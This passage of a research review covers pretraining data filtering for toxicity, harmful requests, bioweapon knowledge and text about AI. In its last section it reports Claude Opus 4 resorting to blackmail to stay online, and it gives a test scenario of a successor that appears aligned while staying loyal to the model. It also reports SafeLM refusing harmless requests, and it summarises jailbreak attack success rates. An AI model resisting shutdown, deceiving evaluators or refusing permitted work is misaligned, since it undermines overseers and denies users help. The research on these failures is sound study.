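Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements exactly. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change, and when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Longpre and colleagues did most of their filtering and scoring within a short period, so comparisons between their own models should be fairly safe, but comparisons with other papers are not. Jigsaw will shut down the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.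 Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference, but these can't be used to score a new model's output.

### Base models and assistants

All the results on toxic output come from base models. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models to answer questions or classify text, but never trained them to behave as assistants. The lasting losses in toxicity recognition therefore show that an ability can stay impaired after fine-tuning, but they don't show that a disposition would also persist. Post-training usually makes models less toxic, which might shrink the differences between filters, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that it can reverse them. Longpre and colleagues could not release their models, so other researchers cannot post-train them or test them for dispositions such as deception or political bias.

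## Training on text from 4chan

Toxicity filters make base models less toxic, but most people use models that have gone through post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard University tested whether the benefit remains after that stage. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum where discussion is often abusive, to a model's pretraining data. This made the base model more toxic. But after several treatments meant to reduce toxicity, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it.

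### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

The Harvard team trained OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different seeds on each mixture. They deliberately exaggerated the 25% maximum to be sure of finding the point where more toxic text stops helping.

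Every model saw the same amount of C4, so none can be worse merely because it saw less clean text. However, models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, by up to 28%. In a check where all models trained on the same total amount of text, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would score about 25%, so these are weak models, and the forum text made little difference to their general ability. Models trained on more 4chan text did get steadily better at recognising toxic text, which is the benefit in the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues had found in base models.

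### Why abusive text might make a model easier to correct

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A concept, or feature, often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Models have to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, so shifting the activations along one also shifts them along others.

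The Harvard team define the entanglement of feature $i$ as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The definition uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere, since a shift towards one is a shift away from the other.

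For example, suppose a model has three features and two dimensions. If their lines are evenly spread, 60° apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two lines are 20° apart and the third is 80° from both, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17 and that of the other two rises to 0.94. In general, when $N$ features share $M$ dimensions and $N > M$, at least one feature must have an entanglement of at least

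$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

The team hypothesizes that filtered text contains few toxic examples, so a model trained on it represents toxicity in nearly the same direction as some unrelated features. Suppressing toxicity would then damage those features too. With more toxic text, the model would learn a more separate direction for toxicity, which developers could suppress with fewer side effects.

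They first tried this on a tiny model with four-dimensional activations. The training data came from three artificial sources, each of which generated sequences of the same four symbols by its own rule. That gives 12 features, for which the formula sets a minimum of 0.43. They made one source rarer than the others and trained ten models on each mixture. As the rare source's share of the data grew, its features became much less entangled and approached the other features' average of about 0.8.

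For OLMo-1B, the researchers trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether a text is toxic. Using 8,960 labelled texts from ToxiGen, they found that the average probe was about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none (p = 0.0002). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, which may matter more than the average because some interventions use only the heads with the most accurate probes.

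This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. All the heads in a model come from the same training run, so the test compares only two runs. Also, an accurate probe shows that toxicity is easy to read from the activations, which is not quite the same as toxicity being only slightly entangled with other features.

Some independent evidence supports the general idea. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They measured how well a simple linear rule captured each relation inside a model, and found a correlation of 0.82 with how often the paired terms appeared together in the training data. In OLMo-1B, a good linear rule consistently existed once the pairs had appeared together about 4,000 times on average, whether that happened early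 or late in training. But they did not manipulate the data, and they left non-factual relations to future work.

### The effect before and after treatment

The Harvard team compared several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models to give respectful output. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction as it generates text, without retraining it. They shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. Finally, they tried two common post-training steps, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers.

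The table compares models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Perspective API scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss is for ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
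| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text scored 8 points higher on ToxiGen than the model trained without it. After every treatment it scored lower, by 20 points with weak steering, 11 with preference training and less than 2 with supervised fine-tuning. Leaving out 4chan can therefore appear to make a model less toxic or more toxic, depending on whether researchers test it before or after treatment.

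A variance decomposition shows how easily an average could hide this. Take the four ToxiGen scores with and without 4chan text, and with and without preference training. Averaged over the two stages, the models score 40.1 without 4chan text and 38.5 with it, which looks like almost no effect. The variances are

$$V_{\text{data}} = 0.83^2 \approx 0.7 \qquad V_{\text{treatment}} = 6.15^2 \approx 37.8 \qquad V_{\text{interaction}} = 4.88^2 \approx 23.8$$

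so the data alone explains 1% of the total, preference training 61%, and the interaction 38%. A multiverse study of filters therefore needs to include the stage of testing as one of its choices. Experiments with text about AI systems also give different answers before and after post-training.

### How strong the evidence is

Strong steering gave the model trained with 4chan text a ToxiGen score of 2.6, the most dramatic result in the table, but it also raised the model's loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model under the same steering. At these losses, the clean model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 5.6%, and the model with 4chan text about 4.0%. A model this badly damaged may avoid toxic text partly because it no longer writes well.

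Comparing models at similar losses is fairer. With medium steering, the model with 4chan text had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the model with 4chan text was much less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 against 13.3. This may be because the team had trained its probes on ToxiGen texts, which could have made the steering work better on that test.

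The results for preference training are more convincing. The two models' losses differed by only 0.02, and the model trained with 4chan text was clearly less toxic on both tests. The same was true of the mixtures with 5%, 15% and 20% 4chan text. On RealToxicityPrompts, the four mixtures with 4chan text scored between 13.0 and 19.9, compared with 29.7 for clean data. Chance is unlikely to have produced gaps this large in four separately trained mixtures. The differences after supervised fine-tuning are small enough that chance might explain them, and two seeds per mixture are too few to rule that out.

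The best proportion of 4chan text is much less certain. The team picked the 10% model for the main comparison because it had the lowest toxicity after steering, so part of that model's advantage may be luck. After preference training, the 15% model had the lowest ToxiGen score. All these figures come from models of one size, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a fifth of the ratio in DataDecide. The researchers advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment.

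Perspective API was the only tool used to score the output. It was not used to select the training data, so the study avoids the problem of filtering and scoring with the same tool. But a model trained on 4chan may have learned a lot of coded slang that the API misses. Human ratings would have helped to check for this.

Training on 4chan text made the model somewhat harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts when combined with strong steering, but no harder without steering.

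### What else is different about 4chan

The Harvard team treats C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes the source of the 4chan text, a collection of about 134.5 million posts made over three and a half years on a single board, "Politically Incorrect". Perspective API gave only 37% of the posts a toxicity score above 0.5. If those posts are of average length, about 4% of a mixture with 10% 4chan text is toxic text from 4chan. C4 is not completely clean either, since Longpre and colleagues' filter, set at the same threshold, removed about a quarter of a version made without the usual word list.

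The two sources also differ in many ways besides abuse. The 4chan posts are short, informal replies in threads that average about 40 posts. About half come from the United States, and many concern elections, race and foreign affairs. Any of these differences could affect later training. A model trained on millions of arguments between strangers might learn more from example conversations than one trained only on web pages. To isolate the effect of toxicity, researchers would have to add the same amount of polite forum text to another model's training data and give that model the same treatments.

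*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a control of this kind in very small models. The researchers removed the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, and the models became significantly less biased. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the content of the removed sentences mattered as well as their number. Unlike the Harvard experiments, these results concern a disposition other than toxicity, but they cover only pretraining and don't show whether the benefit would survive preference training.

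Training on 4chan text may well alter other dispositions too. To make *Yotsuba*, frzr-labs further trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on more than 2 million threads from the same collection. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 56.3 to 48.5, and the rate at which it preferred stereotyped sentences rose from 66.5% to 68.9%. However, frzr-labs did not test other forum text for comparison, and a final training stage using only 4chan text is far more extreme than a 10% share throughout pretraining.

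An earlier model gave the opposite result on truthfulness. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a model on 4chan posts and announced that this had made it more truthful (Fortune, 2022). He also admitted that the improvement might reflect flaws in the test.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Harvard experiment, but several teams have since tested related claims.

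In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, about 30 times as much text as the Harvard team used. Base models that saw only safe text went along with harmful requests more often than models that also saw examples of refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers. This supports the view that a model can need some knowledge of harm to avoid it. It doesn't support adding raw abuse, because most of the extra text taught the model how to respond.

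Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found another case where the effect of pretraining text depends on when researchers measure it. They took a partly trained OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained copies of it on a final 500 million tokens from different sources. They used educational web pages for one copy, and harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts for another. They then gave all the copies the same post-training.

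After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the one trained on the safety text. The protection depended on the safety text coming last, and it nearly disappeared when that text was a tiny fraction of the pretraining data. The three seeds covered post-training and evaluation, so they don't show how much of the gap came from the particular pretraining run, but the effect also appeared in a Pythia model.

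Lu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, the same preference pairs the Harvard team used. Training on these pairs made models less toxic in one experiment and less likely to refuse in the other. Knowing that a model was post-trained, even knowing which preference data was used, is therefore not enough to predict whether a filter's effect will shrink, grow or reverse.

Another alternative to ordinary filtering is to suppress the influence of toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that does this by estimating which training tokens contribute most to toxic output. The method reduced toxicity up to three times as much as methods such as DPO. The Harvard team compared its own approach with labelling toxic text during pretraining, and weak steering of the 10% model did slightly better on ToxiGen than labelling did (16.3 against 19.0). The team did not test a method like IF-GUIDE.

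Another objection is that filtering works for some purposes. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model lacked the knowledge and was slow to learn it even when the researchers trained it on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They suspect that the "bad data" hypothesis holds for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

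Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer an explanation for the difference. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Removing individual medical tokens produced a model that refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Removing whole documents produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The choice between removing tokens and removing documents can therefore also affect a model's disposition after post-training.

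Rathi and Radford think the first model's task was easy because it could learn to refuse whenever the vocabulary was unfamiliar. Filtered models were poor at finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. Toxicity is harder to recognise from unfamiliar vocabulary because abusive text consists largely of ordinary words. Filtered training text still contains those words many times, but it has few examples of people using them to hurt someone.

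## Filters built for safety: removing, rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer who finds a harmful page in the training data can keep it, delete it, label it as harmful, or have a language model rewrite it. The rewritten version can explain the danger or become a conversation in which an assistant refuses to help. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared these treatments in models with 1.7 billion parameters.

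### Five treatments of harmful pages

Each web page received two harm scores from 0 (harmless) to 5, one from a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and one from a language model with written instructions. The page kept the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Such scorers can be badly wrong. Llama 3.1, one of the models tested as a scorer, gave a 4 to a student's article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

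The strictest treatment was to train only on pages that scored 0. The others added something back:

- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts or conversations. The caption of a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a talk between a parent and child about racism.
- **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker politely declines and explains why.
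- **Moral lessons.** The refusal dialogues were the raw material for articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- **Tags.** A special warning token appeared at random places in harmful text, at about 5% of positions. When the finished model writes an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that token.

All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards nearly all harmful requests failed. Maini and colleagues therefore trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals even though the problems are harmless. The table shows the attack success rate after this step, which is the share of harmful requests the model complied with. Each row from the third onwards adds one treatment to the row above.

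| Training text | Attack success | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + tags | 8.4% | not reported |

Filtering out harmful pages alone produced a model that complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never learned how to respond to harm. The full set of treatments cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, with little effect on ability.

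The 5-point rise from filtering is weak evidence that filtering does harm, though. Chang and colleagues found that a single model's refusal rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. If these models vary as much, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of $3.44\sqrt{2} \approx 4.9$ points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 5. Chance could also produce the 5.1-point fall from moral lessons. Maini and colleagues describe that fall as the largest gain, but it is the smallest of the four. It is much harder to attribute to chance the combined fall of 23.8 points from the filtered model to the one with rewriting, refusals and moral lessons.

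The experiment also tested only one, very strict threshold. The results don't show what would happen if a developer removed only pages with scores of 4 or 5, as some might prefer. They also don't show how much each treatment would achieve alone, because the researchers added them in a fixed order. The tags added in the final step are meant to work with SafeBeam, so some of the fall in attack success from 20.0% to 8.4% probably comes from how the model chooses its words rather than from what it learned. But the tags did need to be in the pretraining text. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, attack success was about 30%.

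### The same models under other tests

*Deep Ignorance*, a study that removed text related to biological threats, also ran its own attacks on Maini and colleagues' unfiltered and filtered models. The filtered model was slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one when both were trained to comply with harmful requests, but much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which put examples of compliance in the prompt. The filter could therefore appear to make the model safer or less safe, depending on the attack. These tests also can't rule out a lucky or unlucky training run, because they used the same two models.

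Safety filters might also make a model refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. But in *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the released model, SafeLM, gave a helpful response to 88.7% of everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for their own conventionally trained model. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that it would be culturally inappropriate, and it refused to help advertise nappies. However, the two models also differed in their post-training and in how much text they were trained on, so the treatment of harmful pages may not be the cause.

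### When to introduce the safety text

Sam and colleagues, who include most of the *Safety Pretraining* team, tested whether it matters when this material enters training. They trained one model on the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both as base models and after post-training. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. The exception was an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, which the models with a delayed start resisted much better.

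So the best schedule depends on how the developer will use the model, but the evidence for any particular schedule is weak. Starting earlier also means training on more safety text. The mixture that contains it comes to about 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens, from the earliest start to the latest. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, and infer that timing itself matters. But they apparently did only one pretraining run per schedule, and their error bars cover only repeated sampling of answers. If timing made no difference, one of the two middle schedules would still come out best half the time.

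Average ability scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model with the earliest start scored highest. Most of its lead over the safe-only model came from a trivia test, on which it scored 12.7% and the safe-only model 6.0%. Rewriting may preserve facts that filtering removes. In *Safety Pretraining*, though, training only on harmless pages lowered the score on the same test by just 0.6 points, so the larger loss here could be specific to these runs.

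### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues object to both filtering and rewriting, arguing that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. They demonstrated this in an invented medical world where imaginary drugs lead to good or bad outcomes. Stating that a drug causes a certain illness counts as a harmless warning about side effects, but telling someone which drug would cause that illness counts as harmful, even though it is the same fact in reverse.

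They trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on versions of this world. They then tried to get harmful answers from the models, either by writing the start of the reply or by training them further on harmless examples.

| Training text | Success with a pre-written opening | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
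| All mentions of bad outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety checks added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a bad outcome worked, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. In this world, answering some of those questions requires knowledge of side effects.

Rewriting did worse than removal here but better in *Safety Pretraining*, probably because success means something different in each test. In the invented world, an attack succeeds only if the model names the right drug, and a rewritten warning still contains that fact. *Safety Pretraining* tests whether the model goes along with a request, which it can do without knowing anything useful.

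The safety checks in the last row are Li and colleagues' own proposal. They inserted a short verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every passage of up to 100 words in the pretraining text. Unsafe verdicts also include the type of harm, and the text ends after them, so the model learns to stop. Each verdict applies to the passage just before it, whereas the tags in *Safety Pretraining* may come before the harmful words they refer to.

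They then tested the method on real web text, with models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The four versions below faced harmful requests with a pre-written opening to the reply, and the figures are the shares of answers that complied:

| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pretraining** | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| **Pretraining with checks** | 65.5% | 7.5% |

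Checks in the pretraining text made no difference unless post-training used them too. Post-training accounts for 98% of the variance across these four results, and pretraining and the interaction between the two account for the rest. Pretraining still matters, because adding checks to it cut successful attacks by more than half when post-training also included them. Using checks in both stages also gave the lowest attack success rate at all four model sizes tested, up to 4 billion parameters.

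The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave out two measures used in Li and colleagues' main tests of further training. In those tests, the developer mixes in a few of the model's original post-training examples and prompts the model to begin with a check. Without these measures, attack success rose from 0% to 20.8% after training on mathematics, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after training on harmful answers.

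### Labelling text without deciding what is harmful

Filters and harm tags require developers to decide before pretraining which text is bad. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to postpone that decision in *Steerable by Design*. They labelled each passage with many features of its content and style, and trained a model to predict the passage from its labels and the preceding text. After training, a developer can steer the model by setting the labels.

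To see why this might make a model harder to manipulate, suppose that its training text comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to guess the source from the text so far, so its prediction is an average over the two. If it gives Wikipedia a probability of $w$, and insults follow at a rate of $q_W$ on Wikipedia and $q_R$ on Reddit, it predicts an insult with probability

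$$w\,q_W + (1 - w)\,q_R$$

In an example with invented numbers, the next word is an insult 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia and 5% of the time on Reddit. A model that assigns a 95% probability to the text being from Wikipedia, and 5% to Reddit, gives an insult a probability of about 0.3%. If a user adds a few lines that look like Reddit and the model's probability for Reddit rises to 90%, the probability of an insult rises to 4.5%. A model given a separate label that marks the source as Wikipedia can stay at 0.1%, because the user's text can't change the label.

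Castillo and colleagues took their labels from the internal features of another language model, Gemma 3. They started with 65,536 features, kept 16,261 that seemed meaningful and were neither too rare nor too common, then grouped and selected from these to get 844 labels. Their 3-billion-parameter model was about as easy to steer as Qwen 2.5, an open model of similar size, and much harder for an adversary to steer back, although it had trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A comparison at 400 million parameters is more informative, because the labelled and ordinary models had the same size and training recipe. There, the labelled model was easier to steer and harder for an adversary to steer back.

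This approach keeps the harmful text, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold for removing it, but they do have to make other choices, such as which features count as meaningful and how to group them. The 400-million-parameter model used 2,074 labels because the researchers trained it before they added the final selection step. Steering also differs from refusal, because a model that reliably follows its labels will be only as cautious as the person who sets them.

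### Filters for dangerous knowledge

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* had the narrower aim of keeping a model from learning specialist facts related to biological weapons. The team built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strict version removed every flagged document. The milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept some of them.

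The blocklist removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. With the classifier, the midtraining figure fell to 5.0%. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so it must have removed a lot of ordinary biology text.

The team trained one model on each combination of filters and another on unfiltered text, all with the same number of training tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with two tests. In the multiple-choice test, the model is given four answers and picks one. In the cloze test, it is never given the options together, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

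| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | With classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| With classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter reduced hazardous knowledge, and the differences between filters were much smaller than the difference between filtering and not filtering. The filtered models differ by at most 2.8 points on either test. The multiple-choice test has 868 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences of that size could be chance. The ranking also changes with the test, as the second filter in the table is the best on the multiple-choice test and the worst on the cloze test.

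The choice of test made a bigger difference. One way to express the effect is as the share of above-chance knowledge that the filter removed:

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - 25}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy in percent. The four filters removed between 35% and 50% of this knowledge by the multiple-choice test, and between 84% and all of it by the cloze test. The team suspects that models can answer some multiple-choice questions by spotting patterns in the options. They had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

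Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The highest average score was 57.9%, and nearly all of its lead over the unfiltered model came from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. It's hard to see why removing biology text would help with that, so the gain is probably luck or a side effect of the replacement documents.

The filters in the table are all fairly aggressive. The team also trained a model with a much higher classifier threshold, 0.5 instead of 0.0105, which removed only 0.9% of pretraining documents and 2.0% of midtraining documents. They left that model out of this comparison, so it is unclear how little text a developer could remove and still get the benefit.

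### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They built six classifiers and tested most of them on artificial documents written by the company's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

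Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues compared three filters based on the small model. One used the small model alone, one added a list of dangerous names, and one added Claude as a second step. Adding the list did not consistently help. Adding Claude left the trained model with slightly more hazardous knowledge than no filtering. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Claude had done well.

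Here, a developer who chose a filter by its classifier's accuracy would have picked the wrong one. This is awkward because accuracy is the obvious evidence to use and is much easier to measure than the filter's effect on a trained model.

With the small model alone, accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. By the formula above, this is a loss of $1 - 5.8/8.7 \approx 33\%$ of the above-chance knowledge. Scores for general knowledge, science, prose and code did not fall significantly, while mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. Chen and colleagues report their chosen threshold, 0.939, but not the share of documents it removed, so readers cannot compare its strictness with that of the *Deep Ignorance* filters. They suggest that the same method could remove research on how AI systems might deceive people, which would target a model's inclinations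 as well as its abilities.

### Removing facts and teaching refusal

The contrast between these experiments supports the distinction *Deep Ignorance* makes between facts and tendencies. Its filters kept models ignorant even after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* was still easy to talk into complying. A model can't supply a specialist fact that it never learned and can't work out. Complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can still do it after harmful text is removed, and the removal may also take out examples of how to refuse.

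Filtering out facts has limits. Li and colleagues' work with imaginary drugs shows that a model may infer a missing fact from related ones, and removing those as well also removes useful knowledge. A user can also supply the missing fact. When the *Deep Ignorance* team put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, prevented this, but its effect wore off quickly with further training on harmless text. Such training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Combining the two methods partly makes up for the weaknesses of each, but no combination withstood further training on dangerous text followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

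The half about refusal is less certain. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters changed a tendency by removal alone, at least in base models. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained only on harmless pages also learned to refuse from ordinary post-training, but its refusals did not last. Pretraining on text that handles harmful topics well may therefore be needed to make refusals last, not to teach them. Even that durability has limits. When Li and colleagues trained SafeLM on harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on it rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% with SafeBeam.

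It's also unclear whether the effect came from the information about harm in the refusal dialogues or from the large amount of practice they gave the model at declining requests. To find out, researchers could train one model on those dialogues and another on the same number of refusals that involve no harm, such as an assistant declining to guess a stranger's age. If both models kept refusing harmful requests equally well after further training, practice would be the better explanation.

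## Removing or adding text about AI systems

Harm filters keep most text about AI systems, since a film plot about a scheming computer contains neither abuse nor dangerous instructions. Such text may still affect a model's character. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to try to stay online. The company now thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

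A language model learns to predict how different kinds of characters behave. If the AI systems in its training data often lie or seize power, a model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" may predict the same behaviour for itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Removing text about AI, or adding stories about AI systems that behave well, could then make a model safer.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested both removing and adding text about AI systems. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

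### The blocklist and the added documents

The keyword filter removes every page that contains any of 221 terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removes pages that contain, anywhere in the text, both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from one of several lists of mostly negative terms, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "evil". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced what was removed by repeating pages that had passed.

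For the opposite treatment, which added text about AI, language models wrote almost 15 million documents, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each document describes an AI facing a dilemma based on a test question, the aligned or misaligned action it takes, and why it rejects the alternative. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Both models trained on unfiltered text, with the aligned documents added for one and the misaligned documents for the other. The added documents made up about 1% of each model's training tokens.

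The test consists of 4,174 forced-choice questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from publications on AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, even if its own preferences are lost, or it can make a successor that is loyal to the model but appears aligned to evaluators. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, using four wordings with the options in both orders.

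Of these questions, 2,671 come from blog posts, essays, podcasts and similar sources, and have matching documents. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to situations the added documents do not cover.

### Misalignment rates before and after post-training

All the models then had the same post-training on example conversations and preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action after post-training, with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

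| Training text | Base, articles | Base, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered + misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered + aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Filtered + aligned documents | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |

Before post-training, the filter lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding aligned documents lowered it by 36 and 34 points, respectively. Adding misaligned documents raised it by only 6 points on the questions they matched and did not raise it on the others.

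This asymmetry is hard to explain if a model simply reflects the balance of the texts it has read, as in the formula that Mohri and colleagues use for factual answers. Suppose natural text about AI has a weight of $w$ in the model's answer and the added documents have the rest. Aligned documents cut the rate from 45% to 9%, so

$$0.45\,w = 0.09 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 0.2$$

The same weight of misaligned documents should then have raised the rate to

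$$0.45 \times 0.2 + 0.8 = 89\%$$

The actual figure was 51%. One possible reason is that both kinds of documents discuss both options, so the model learns what the better choice would have been even from a story about an AI that misbehaves.

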